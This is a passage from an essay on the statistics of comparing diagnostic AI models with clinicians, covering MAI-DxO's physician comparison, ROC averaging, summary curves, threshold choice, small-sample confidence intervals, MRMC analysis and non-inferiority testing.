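### MAI-DxO with and without the textbooks

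Missing resources can affect a comparison of complete diagnoses as much as a comparison of single-image readings. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has a language model play a panel of five doctors with different roles. For example, one keeps a list of likely diseases and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The panel decides what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

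*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system then asks questions and orders tests in a text chat. A separate language model answers from the case file and makes up plausible results for tests the file doesn't cover. Another language model scores the final diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of four or five counts as correct.

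Twenty-one physicians from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years of experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. On average, they completed 36 cases each and spent about 12 minutes per case. Their accuracy was 19.9%, and the best physician reached 41%. MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3 model, scored between 80% and 85.5% on the full set of 304 cases, depending on its settings. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference between the two sets doesn't explain the physicians' lower accuracy.

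Nori and colleagues did not let the physicians use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They had good reasons. The original cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer, and some search engines add AI-written summaries, which would have made the physicians' score partly a measure of AI. But the ban puts the physicians at a greater disadvantage than a language model, because the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of medical text, while a family doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally look it up.

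The physicians also had no colleagues to consult, and referring her to a haematologist did not count as a diagnosis, although it is often the right decision for a generalist with a patient like this. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team of generalists and specialists.

Higher spending on questions and tests does not explain the gap. The physicians spent an average of $2,963 per case, and a version of MAI-DxO with a budget scored 79.9% at $2,396.

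In October 2026, Microsoft published a new version of the study in Science, which Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the same day. The new version adds results for physicians with reference materials, which a Reuters story, KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), describes as textbooks and the internet. The researchers also added a second group of cases from a large database of emergency room admissions. The 2026 figures below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

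| | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, hard published cases, no references | 80–85.5% | 19.9% | 60–66 |
| 2026, hard published cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| 2026, hard published cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| 2026, more typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |

If the physicians with and without references were equally skilled, the references raised accuracy by 14 points and closed almost a quarter of the gap. These figures could overstate the benefit of looking things up legitimately, because physicians with internet access might have come across some of the published cases. The original ban was meant to prevent that.

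The change of cases mattered about as much. MAI-DxO scored three points lower on the emergency cases than on the hard published ones, but the physicians scored higher. If the physicians had references for the emergency cases too, the easier cases raised their score by 11 points. If they had none, the right comparison is with the 22% they scored on the hard cases without references, and the easier cases raised their score by 25 points. Either way, the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians on the emergency cases is little more than half the gap on the hard cases without references.

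A lead of 33 points is still very large, and missing textbooks no longer plausibly explain the lead of 47 points on the hard cases. It is less clear how MAI-DxO would compare with the specialist teams who usually solve such cases, because the study compared it with individual physicians, as EconoTimes notes. The physicians could also ask about a patient only in writing, so they couldn't learn from how ill the patient looked. Like other test sets without negatives, the hard published cases include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

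Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a much smaller gap. An OpenAI model given patients' medical profiles and histories was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency room cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The AI system, the cases and the scoring all differ from Microsoft's, so we can't attribute the smaller gap to any one of them. AI's lead in these studies ranges from 12 points to more than 60, so we shouldn't treat any one of these numbers as the general difference between AI and physicians.

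Microsoft next plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. The physicians would regain some of what they lost by working through a chat window.

### The case for equal inputs

Giving the clinician and the model the same image and nothing else is defensible because it isolates the skill of reading the image. If only the dermatologists were told that a mole had grown, they might outperform the network just because growth is a useful clue. Image reading is also the skill that matters for some uses. For example, software that sorts overnight scans so that a radiologist sees the urgent ones first may have only the scans to work with.

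The model may also be missing information. In Haenssle's studies the networks never received the clinical information, and in the retinopathy study they processed one photograph at a time, although software could combine all the photographs from an examination. Many current models accept text and several images together. Restoring all the missing information to the clinicians but none to such a model would bias the comparison in the clinicians' favor, and the model might gain more from a patient's records than the clinicians do.

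But restricting both sides to the same inputs is a bigger change for clinicians than for the model. A network trained on single images loses nothing when it is tested on single images, while a clinician who has spent 20 years comparing this year's scan with last year's can no longer make a comparison that the job depends on. Clinicians also lose things that the study can't give the model, such as responsibility for a patient or the chance to examine one. If the model wins under these conditions, that is good evidence that it extracts more from the image. The study has not tested whether a patient would be better off with the model's diagnosis, because that depends on what each side would have available in the clinic, which the study removed.

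## How should one model be compared with several clinicians?

A reader study usually gives a whole ROC curve for the model but only one operating point for each clinician. Claiming that the model beat "the clinicians" requires reducing their points to a single standard and choosing a point on the model's curve to compare with it. Either choice can change whether the model or the clinicians appear better, even with the same cases and answers.

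### Why the average reader is worse than the readers

In an invented example, one radiologist has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and another has 70% and 95%. Averaging each measure separately gives a reader with 82.5% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. But both radiologists have a d′ of 2.17, so in the bell-curve model they differ only in how readily they call a case positive, and their points lie on the same ROC curve. That curve passes through 86% sensitivity and 86% specificity. A deep learning model with 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity therefore beats the "average reader" on both measures but lies below the radiologists' curve.

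An ROC curve normally bulges towards the top left of the plot, so a straight line between two of its points runs below it. Averaging two readers' sensitivity and specificity gives the midpoint of that line, which understates their performance. The gap is small when the readers' operating points are close together. If one radiologist has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity and another has 80% and 90%, the average is 85% on both measures, while the curve passes through 85.6% on both. Readers' operating points are often much further apart in reader studies, as they were in VIPER.

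*Human Versus Machine*, a 2021 methods paper, points out that a model can do worse than every reader at that reader's own operating point and still do better than the readers' average. Suppose a model with a d′ of 2.1 is compared with two radiologists. At the first radiologist's specificity, the model's sensitivity is 94.2% and the radiologist's is 95%. At the second's specificity, the model's is 67.5% and the radiologist's is 70%. At the radiologists' average specificity of 82.5%, however, the model's sensitivity is 87.8%, about five points above their average sensitivity.

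Studies often average the readers' sensitivity and specificity separately before comparing them with the AI's. In *Docs are ROCs* (2020), the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner cites a systematic review in which over 70% of the studies that compared AI with people reported such averages. A 2025 mammography study, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, did the same.

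Still, if a clinic assigns each case at random to one of the two radiologists, its patients do get the average sensitivity and specificity of 82.5%. Giving every case to the model, which has 84% for both, would find more disease and raise fewer false alarms. Inconsistency between clinicians is harmful, and a model with one threshold removes it. The average is therefore a reasonable standard for replacing clinicians who keep their present habits, but a poor measure of how well they can tell diseased cases from healthy ones. Even when used to decide on replacement, a reader study will overstate the harm from inconsistency if readers differ more in the laboratory than at work, as Gur and colleagues found.

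An average can also hide who lost. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), three radiologists looked for a type of bowel blockage on children's radiographs. Their overall specificity was 77.1%, significantly below the AI's 81.7%. Individually, they scored 55%, 87.2% and 89%, so two of the three had a higher specificity than the AI, though not significantly so. (The AI's lead in sensitivity was much larger, at 81.7% to 49.7%.)

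### Fitting a curve through the clinicians

Researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test face the same problem, because each study contributes one pair of sensitivity and specificity values. They usually solve it with a summary ROC curve. Oakden-Rayner and his statistics professor, Lyle Palmer, proposed treating each clinician in a reader study like a separate study in a meta-analysis.

The method converts each reader's sensitivity and specificity to log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. It then fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the pairs, with an average and a spread for each measure and a correlation between them. The correlation is usually negative, because readers who catch more cases tend to raise more false alarms. The fit gives more weight to readers who read more cases and allows for chance variation in each reader's score. Converting the result back to percentages gives a summary point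 and a curve.

Two readers are too few for a proper fit, but they illustrate the conversion. The log odds of 95% and 70% are 2.94 and 0.85. Their mean is 1.90, which converts back to 87%. This is close to the 86% on the bell-curve ROC curve and above the plain average of 82.5%.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied the method to two of the best-known early comparisons. In *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) tested a network on several tasks, one of which used 130 photographs, 33 of melanomas and 97 of harmless moles. For each photograph, 22 dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) compared a network with four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on 420 chest radiographs.

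| | Model's AUC | Clinicians' summary AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Pneumonia, 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

The dermatologists are ahead of the network on the summary curve, although Esteva and colleagues had described it as outperforming the average of the dermatologists. In the pneumonia comparison, the model stays ahead, but its score falls within the radiologists' interval, so the result doesn't support the original claim of "a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Oakden-Rayner notes that at the average radiologist's specificity, the confidence region covers sensitivities from about 30% to 70%.

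Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's reanalysis also has weaknesses. They read the clinicians' points off published figures and reported no intervals for the models, so readers cannot tell whether 0.97 is reliably better than 0.94. Their 0.77 for the pneumonia model differs slightly from the 0.788 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported.

Esteva and colleagues wrote that most dermatologists' points lay below the network's curve, which is hard to reconcile with the higher AUC that the fitted curve gives the dermatologists. The discrepancy may arise because the AUC covers the whole plot, including regions where no dermatologist worked and the curve is an extrapolation. The summary method can also err against clinicians, and Oakden-Rayner mentions simulations in which it persistently underestimated performance. It also understates the uncertainty that comes from giving every reader the same cases.

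In Haenssle and colleagues' 2018 melanoma study, the comparison of areas depends heavily on the curve assumed for the dermatologists. *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection*, a systematic review, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the network and a mean "ROC area" of 0.79 for the dermatologists. That 0.79 is the mean of their 86.6% sensitivity and 71.3% specificity, which equals the area under two straight lines joining a single point to the corners of the plot. The study therefore seems to have compared the area under a full curve with a one-point area. If we instead assume bell-curve score distributions, the ROC curve through the same point has an AUC of 0.88, higher than the network's. Yet at the dermatologists' sensitivity, the network was clearly more specific. Comparing performance at an operating point where clinicians work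 requires fewer assumptions than comparing areas.

In their next study, *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, the pneumonia group (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) fitted a smooth, symmetric curve through the points of nine radiologists themselves. For pneumonia, the new network's AUC was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823, a difference that was not statistically significant. Across 14 findings, the network was significantly better on one and the radiologists on three. The network, the readers and the reference standard had all changed since 2017, so the more modest conclusion can't be attributed to the fitted curve alone.

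### Asking clinicians for a score out of 100

Researchers can ask each clinician to rate their confidence in every answer, then plot a separate curve for each clinician instead of fitting one across all of them. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* (Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies of this kind. According to Oakden-Rayner, 31 of the 51 studies it found used confidence scores for tasks where clinicians don't normally give them.

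*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes a problem with confidence scores. Ten radiologists looked for polyps on CT scans of the bowel from 107 patients, with and without detection software. They were supposed to score each suspicious spot from 1 to 100, using scores below 25 for spots that were probably not polyps. Instead, they scored almost only the spots they believed were polyps, usually with high confidence. The analysts had to enter a zero for each patient without a score, which made zero every reader's most common score.

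Such scores give a few points crowded into one part of the ROC plot, so the software has to extrapolate the rest of the curve. For one reader, three standard methods gave AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95 from the same scores. Another reader had only two false positives, with scores of 40 and 50. When the researchers changed both scores to 70, as if the reader had been more confident in both mistakes, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96.

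The conclusions changed too. With the software, three of the radiologists gained 13 to 22 points of sensitivity and lost 4 to 15 points of specificity, but their AUCs fell. Mallett and colleagues chose five readers to illustrate these problems, so the examples are probably worse than typical.

Ratings work better when clinicians already use them, as radiologists do when they grade breast lesions, or when the scale produces points spread well along the ROC curve. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), one radiologist's mammography scores gave an AUC of 0.934 when it was calculated directly and 0.921 after curve fitting. The analysis used a single radiologist to avoid the drawbacks of averaging across readers.

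### Where the model's threshold comes from

Clinicians commit to an operating point without seeing the right answers, so a fair test requires choosing the model's threshold without them too. If researchers choose the threshold that does best on the test cases, they fit it to chance features of that sample, and testing on the same cases then overstates the model's accuracy.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues measured this bias for a questionnaire in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024). They drew simulated studies from the records of 44,503 people and chose the best cut-off within each one. On average, sensitivity was 6.4 percentage points too high in studies with 100 participants and 1.8 points too high in studies with 1,000. About a tenth of the people had major depression, so the larger studies contained about 100 positive cases,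 as many as a balanced set of 200. The bias in a balanced set of that size is probably closer to two points than to six, but two points can still change the result of a close comparison. Rajpurkar's group avoided the problem in 2018 by setting thresholds on a separate tuning set.

The ROC plot can lead to a less obvious version of the same mistake. A claim that the model's curve passes above 20 clinicians' dots allows the model up to 20 thresholds, each chosen for comparison with one clinician. In use, the model will have one threshold, at which it may be more specific but less sensitive than some of these clinicians.

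Many researchers instead match the model to the clinicians on sensitivity or specificity and compare the other measure, but the choice of which to match affects how large the difference looks. In a 2019 comparison by Brinker and colleagues, which the same melanoma review summarises, 157 dermatologists had an average sensitivity of 74.1% and an average specificity of 60%. The network's specificity was 26.5 percentage points higher than theirs when matched on sensitivity, but its sensitivity was only 13.4 points higher when matched on specificity. Both differences also include the penalty for averaging.

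In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) did both kinds of matching on 257,671 Danish mammograms, 0.8% of which were from women with cancer. They compared the model with the first of the two radiologists who had read each mammogram.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| AI, matched on sensitivity | 63.7% | 96.5% |
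| AI, matched on specificity | 58.6% | 97.8% |

The deficit of 1.3 points means 3,369 more women recalled, an increase of 48%, though it looks milder than the deficit of 5.1 points, which means 104 more missed cancers. Choosing between the two thresholds means deciding whether finding one more cancer is worth about 32 extra recalls. Elhakim and colleagues set both thresholds on the test data, which matters little because the data include more than 2,000 cancers.

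### Which clinicians?

A panel's mean performance depends on which clinicians are recruited. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a skin-lesion study by Tschandl's team with 95 readers. The mean AUC was 0.655 for beginners, 0.690 for intermediate readers, 0.741 for experts and 0.695 overall. A model with an AUC of 0.72 would score above the overall mean but below the expert mean.

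Some studies still pool junior and senior readers. *FOCUS* (2026) compared the mean of six such readers with a model that helps pathologists classify tissue during brain and spinal surgery. Other studies separate the two groups. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, a 2024 breast ultrasound study, senior radiologists did better than the model at two of three cut-offs on their usual rating scale, but not at the third or when they had to choose between benign and malignant.

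With a small panel, a single reader can determine the result of the comparison. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) compared software for detecting bleeding in the brain with two readers. Only one reader was significantly more sensitive than the best of the three programs.

Comparing a model with the best reader on a panel can mislead, because the top score is partly luck. If ten equally skilled readers are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors on 200 cases, the best of them will score about 89% on average. To test whether a model beats the best clinician, researchers would have to identify that clinician on one set of cases and compare the model with them on another.

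A majority vote can be even harder to beat. If five readers are each right on 80% of cases and their errors are independent, their majority is right on 94%. Real readers tend to get the same cases wrong, so the gain is smaller. On Lotfinia and colleagues' selected set, the three radiologists' majority vote scored below the best of the three. A vote also represents the judgment of a committee, which few hospitals could convene for every scan.

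### Matching the comparison to the decision

*Human Versus Machine* recommends replacing a single verdict with a "dominance table", which lists the best operating point, human or machine, for each range of prevalence and relative cost. The calculation is the same as for net benefit. At 1% prevalence, the two invented radiologists and the 84%/84% model give:

| False alarms acceptable per extra case (R) | Highest net benefit |
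|---|---|
| Below 7 | Call nobody positive |
| 7 to 78 | Second radiologist (70%/95%) |
| 78 to 126 | Model (84%/84%) |
| 126 to 1,386 | First radiologist (95%/70%) |
| Above 1,386 | Call everybody positive |

The model beat the average reader on both measures, but it is the best choice only in a narrow range. Moving its threshold would widen that range only slightly, to between about 75 and 131. The table assumes that a clinic could send every case to whichever radiologist suits it, which is rarely possible. With a large panel, the table also favors readers who did well by chance, and the paper leaves chance variation to later work.

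Different decisions call for different opponents:

| Practical question | Useful comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the model tell these cases apart better than clinicians do? | The model's curve against a summary curve, within the range where clinicians work |
| What would change if the model took over cases that these clinicians now share? | The model at one fixed threshold against their average sensitivity and specificity |
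| Should patients who now see a specialist get the model's answer instead? | The model against specialists only |
| Could the model help where no specialist is available? | The model against the generalists or trainees who see those patients |
| Could the model replace one of two readers? | The team with the model against the team without it |

Comparing a model with one clinician may not show how well a team would perform with the model in it. In Denmark, two radiologists read each mammogram, and an experienced colleague settles disagreements. The team had a sensitivity of 73.9% and a specificity of 97.9%. The AI matched on specificity was 15 percentage points less sensitive than the team. When Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with this AI, the team's sensitivity was 74.6% and its specificity 97.9%, with no significant difference from the original team.

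Although the AI was worse than the first reader, it could take that reader's place because it found different cancers. It flagged 109 of the 562 cancers that came to light between screening rounds, compared with the first reader's 39, but it missed more of the cancers that the radiologists had detected at screening. The simulated team needed the third radiologist for 4.0% of mammograms instead of 2.9%. Where the original screening had not needed a third opinion, the researchers simulated one with the accuracy of the real arbitrators, so the result depends on radiologists treating the AI's disagreements much as they treat a colleague's.

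## How much can a hundred cases and a few readers establish?

The Danish screening study had more than 250,000 mammograms, enough to measure a difference of 1.3 percentage points in specificity. The median reader study in Zhao and colleagues' review had about 160 images. In a set of 50 positives and 50 negatives, each case changes sensitivity or specificity by two percentage points, so a gap that looks large may reflect only four or five cases.

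### The margin of error on 50 cases

Suppose that a model finds 45 of 50 cancers. Its sensitivity on this set is 90%, but another 50 cancers of the same kind would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. One formula that works well in small samples is the Wilson interval, which Kian Ara and colleagues used for some of their results. For a share p of n cases, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

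[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

If a model detects 45 of 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 79% to 96%, so it might miss one cancer in five or fewer than one in 20. If it detects 450 of 500, the interval is 87% to 92%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many cancer cases.

The interval for specificity is just as wide, and at low prevalence it matters more. The invented model with 90% specificity raised 990 false alarms per 10,000 people at 1% prevalence. If that 90% came from correctly classifying 45 of 50 negative cases, the true number of false alarms could be from about 430 to 2,100.

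A model that raises no false alarms in 50 negatives could still have a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If it raises a false alarm on a share f of healthy people, the chance of seeing none in 50 negatives is (1 − f)⁵⁰, which is 5% when f is 5.8%. The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the upper limit at 3/n, or 6% here. Among 10,000 people at 1% prevalence, 9,900 are healthy, and 6% of them is about 590 false alarms. If the model also finds 90 of the 100 cases, its PPV could be anywhere from 13% to 100%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 negatives with no false alarms.

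A balanced subset therefore gives the weakest evidence about the false alarm rate, the figure that matters most in screening. Studies of ordinary screening estimate sensitivity less precisely than specificity. In *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*, the AI's specificity was 93.0%, with an interval of 92.9% to 93.2%. Its sensitivity was 67.1%, with a much wider interval of 58.8% to 74.8%, because very few of the women had cancer.

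### Only the disagreements count

When a model and a clinician read the same cases, McNemar's test compares their accuracy using only the cases that one got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which is better. If the two are equally accurate, each of these cases is equally likely to favor the model or the clinician, and the P value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

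The same lead in accuracy can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many cases the model and the clinician disagreed on. Suppose the model gets 8 more cases right than the clinician, out of 100. If they disagreed on only 8 cases and the model was right on all of them, P is .008. If they disagreed on 48, with the model right on 28 and the clinician on 20, P is .31. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the two accuracy figures alone.

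*Artificial Intelligence-Based Classification of Spitz Tumors* (Lucassen, Romers and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with four pathologists on 100 cases, about half of them Spitz tumours and half melanomas. Spitz tumours are usually harmless skin growths that mostly appear in young people, but they can look like melanoma under the microscope. The pathologists, who had at least five years' experience in skin pathology, used one slide per case and the patient's clinical information. The model received only the slide and classified 89 cases correctly.

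The paper reports each pathologist's accuracy and a corrected P value. Together these are enough to work out the other columns of this table:

| | Cases right | Only the model right | Only the pathologist right | P, uncorrected | P, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 81 | 13 | 5 | .10 | .39 |
| Pathologist 2 | 79 | 15 | 5 | .04 | .17 |
| Pathologist 3 | 71 | 22 | 4 | .0005 | .002 |
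| Pathologist 4 | 76 | 21 | 8 | .02 | .10 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each P value by the number of comparisons, because running four tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be "significant" by chance. Three of the four gaps have uncorrected P values below the usual limit of .05. After correction, only one does, and a 13-point lead over the fourth pathologist isn't significant.

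The pathologists also had to name the type of genetic change behind each Spitz tumour and say whether it was benign, intermediate or malignant. They saw these questions only for cases they had called Spitz tumours, which left between 39 and 50 cases per comparison. The model scored 52% and 54% on the two questions, and the pathologists averaged 35% and 36%. None of the eight individual differences was significant. If either the model or the pathologist, but not both, is right in 17 of 43 cases, the split has to be at least 15 to 2, a gap of 30 percentage points, to remain significant after the correction, so a study of this size can't distinguish a real advantage of 17 points from luck.

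### Readers are a sample too

Each of these tests compares the model with one particular pathologist. Most people who read such a study want to know about pathologists in general. The four who took part are a sample of them, just as the 100 cases are a sample of tumours. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis accounts for the uncertainty from both samples.

When J readers and one model all read the same cases, the variance of the average gap between them is roughly

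s²/J + C.

Here s² is the variance of the readers' scores, and C is the uncertainty that all the gaps share because every reader was compared with the same model on the same cases. Adding readers shrinks the first term but not C, which shrinks only when the researchers add cases.

A single fixed model is hard to fit into this scheme. It gives practically the same answers every time, but its score would change with a different set of cases. Testing whether the readers' average differs from the model's score, as if that score were a known constant, ignores this variation. Chakraborty's *Standalone CAD*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains how to account for it. The analyst subtracts the model's score from each reader's score on the same cases, then estimates how much these differences would vary with other readers and other cases.

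The chapter's example compares nine radiologists with an older detection program on 200 mammograms, 80 of which show a malignant mass. The second measure in the table is the share of masses correctly located at a false-positive rate of 20%.

| | Program | Radiologists | P, readers vary | P, readers and cases vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.817 | 0.849 | .012 | .32 |
| Masses located | 59% | 71% | .00015 | .042 |

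The radiologists' lead in AUC looks convincing only for these 200 mammograms. When the analysis accounts for variation between cases, the interval for the lead runs from −0.031 to 0.094, which includes zero. The larger lead in locating masses remains significant, but only barely.

In the AUC comparison, s²/J is about 0.0001 and C is about 0.0009, so the cases account for nine tenths of the variance. Adding more radiologists, however many, would reduce the standard error only from 0.032 to 0.030. With the same nine radiologists, a lead of this size would need about 900 cases to be significant.

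Some studies make the opposite simplification and account only for variation among cases. *FOCUS* tested its model against the mean of six readers by randomly reversing the difference on each case 10,000 times, so its P values apply only to those six readers. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) compared 32 clinicians with and without AI. It avoided this problem by repeatedly resampling the clinicians and, separately, the patients, and recalculating the results each time. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* also treated both readers and cases as random.

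MRMC analysis doesn't always make a result weaker. In the Spitz study, the model's lead over the four pathologists averaged 12 points on the main task. Even if chance in the selection of cases affected all four leads equally, the standard error of that average would be about 5 points, including the uncertainty from the choice of pathologists. A single test of the average lead would therefore give a P value of about .02 or lower. This calculation is rough because four pathologists are too few to show reliably how much pathologists vary, but the evidence for the model on this task is stronger than three non-significant results out of four suggest.

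Papers often leave out the data needed for such calculations. Zhao and colleagues found that only two of their 34 studies gave enough information to calculate an interval for the difference between reading with and without AI. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) found no study that reported the paired results for individual readers and cases. They warn that their own pooled intervals are "likely too narrow".

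### 552 readers and 120 cases

Every reader in British breast screening regularly takes a test of 60 difficult cases as part of a quality-assurance scheme called PERFORMS. In *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm*, Chen, Taib and Darker (2023) ran a commercial program on two of these tests and compared it with the 552 people who had taken both. The 2025 follow-up, *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, used the same program on ten tests.

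| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 552 | 1,258 |
| Women in the test sets | 120 | 600 |
| Breasts with cancer | 70 | 318 |
| AUC, AI and readers | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.942 and 0.878 |
| P for the difference in AUC | .15 | below .01 |
| Sensitivity, AI and readers | 84% and 90% | 88.7% and 87.5% |
| Specificity, AI and readers | 89% and 76% | 87.4% and 79.2% |

The 2023 study had about a hundred times as many readers as a typical one and still couldn't establish the software's five-point lead in AUC. Its 552 readers gave a very precise estimate of how well people do on those 120 cases, but if the 70 cancers among them happened to suit the software, more readers couldn't have corrected for that. In a later study, five times as many cases made the lead significant. That study also had more readers and a slightly larger gap, but extra readers add little when there are already 552.

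The program's six-point deficit in sensitivity disappeared in the larger study, so it may well have been due to chance. Its advantage in specificity was significant in both studies.

### 98 photographs, eight infants

All these calculations assume independent cases, but researchers often count several images of one patient as separate cases. The best network in the retinopathy study had an AUC of 0.929, and a standard formula that treats the 98 photographs as independent gives an interval of about 0.88 to 0.98.

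But only three of the eight infants had plus disease. Kian Ara and colleagues therefore resampled infants instead of photographs, keeping each infant's photographs together. The interval widened to 0.752–0.999. When they left out one infant at a time, the AUC ranged from 0.838 to 0.989.

The effect on sensitivity was larger. At the standard threshold, the network flagged 33 of the 51 plus-labelled photographs, or 65%. Of these 33, 28 came from one infant with 30 photographs. The network flagged 5 of the second infant's 20 photographs and missed the only photograph of the third. If each infant counts equally, the sensitivity is 39%.

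Resampling can't fully make up for a small sample. Resampling three infants with replacement can produce only ten different combinations, and none of them includes an infant unlike those three. Kian Ara and colleagues call their intervals exploratory for this reason.

*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* (Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues, 2025) criticises an even more extreme example, a study of AI software for X-rays of dogs and cats. The study had 50 cases, but 11 radiologists and the software recorded so many findings on them that the analysis contained over 16,000 data points, or about 320 per case. The researchers tested these data points as if they were independent. If any two data points from the same case have a correlation of just 0.05, the 16,000 carry about as much information as 940 independent ones.

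### When "no significant difference" means "we can't tell"

The smaller a study is, the more likely it is to find no significant difference, so a non-significant result alone isn't evidence of equality. In the 2023 PERFORMS study, the program's sensitivity was 84% and the readers' was 90%, with a P value of .34. If we take the readers' 90% as exact, the interval for the program runs from 74% to 91%. The program might have been as good as the readers or missed more than twice as many cancers. The researchers had planned the study to detect an odds ratio of 3.5, which corresponds to a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 72%.

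Chen and colleagues wrote that the test sets were too small to demonstrate equivalence, but still called the program's performance "comparable". Later citations can easily leave out such caveats. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* (2026) cites the work as "a large multi-reader study" that found no significant difference, without mentioning the number of cases.

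*TriALS* (2026), a benchmark for outlining liver lesions on CT, has an even wider range. Two readers outlined the lesions in 16 cases, and their overlap averaged 0.742 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of 0.540 to 0.934. The best algorithm scored 0.791, which the paper calls "consistent with human-level performance", but a score of 0.55 would also fall within the interval. The paper cautions that the interval is only an approximate reference range.

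The veterinary study declared its software equivalent to the best radiologist after a test gave a P value of about .08. Joslyn and colleagues point out that with 50 cases, the nonsignificant result could reflect a lack of statistical power.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the model is not unacceptably worse than the clinicians. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the largest deficit they would accept. They conclude that the model is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for its difference from the clinicians lies above that limit. An equivalence test also limits how much better the model can be. A study that is too small fails these tests, whereas with an ordinary significance test the researchers would have reported "no difference".

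Suppose the margin is five points, and a model and a clinician each find 90% of cancers but disagree on 10% of them. With 50 cancers, the standard error of the difference is 4.5 points, so even if they tie, the model could still be almost nine points worse. A tie would rule out a deficit of more than five points only with about 155 cancers. To have an 80% chance of ruling it out, the researchers need about 315 cancers, or 630 cases in a balanced set. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar sample size for a different task. Its researchers calculated that four human readers would need to read at least 640 different cases between them to show that a model performed similarly to them.

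Choosing a non-inferiority margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, and a wide margin makes the test easy to pass. If clinicians find 90% of cancers, a ten-point margin allows a model that misses twice as many to be called non-inferior.

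## Do results on balanced subsets predict performance in clinical use?

To find out whether the results of a reader study carry over to the clinic, researchers have to compare clinicians' test scores with their performance at work, or study how software performs in the hospitals that use it. A larger sample only makes the reader study's results more precise. Most of the evidence on whether results carry over comes from breast screening, because cancer registries record which women developed the disease after a normal mammogram.

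### Clinicians' test scores and their record at work

In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set* (2017), Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four sets of 109 screening mammograms. About two years later, 48 of them read a fifth set. The researchers then compared the test results with the radiologists' record in ordinary screening, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the radiologists come in the same order in both settings and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

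Across all five sets, the correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, and neither differed significantly from zero. The correlations were higher on the two sets that had only 15 cancers, many of them subtle, at 0.46 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69) and 0.24 for specificity. They were close to zero on the two sets with 30 cancers. For these figures, a panel of experts decided which women the radiologists should have recalled. Even the sets with 30 cancers were only 28% positive, so the study didn't test a balanced subset.

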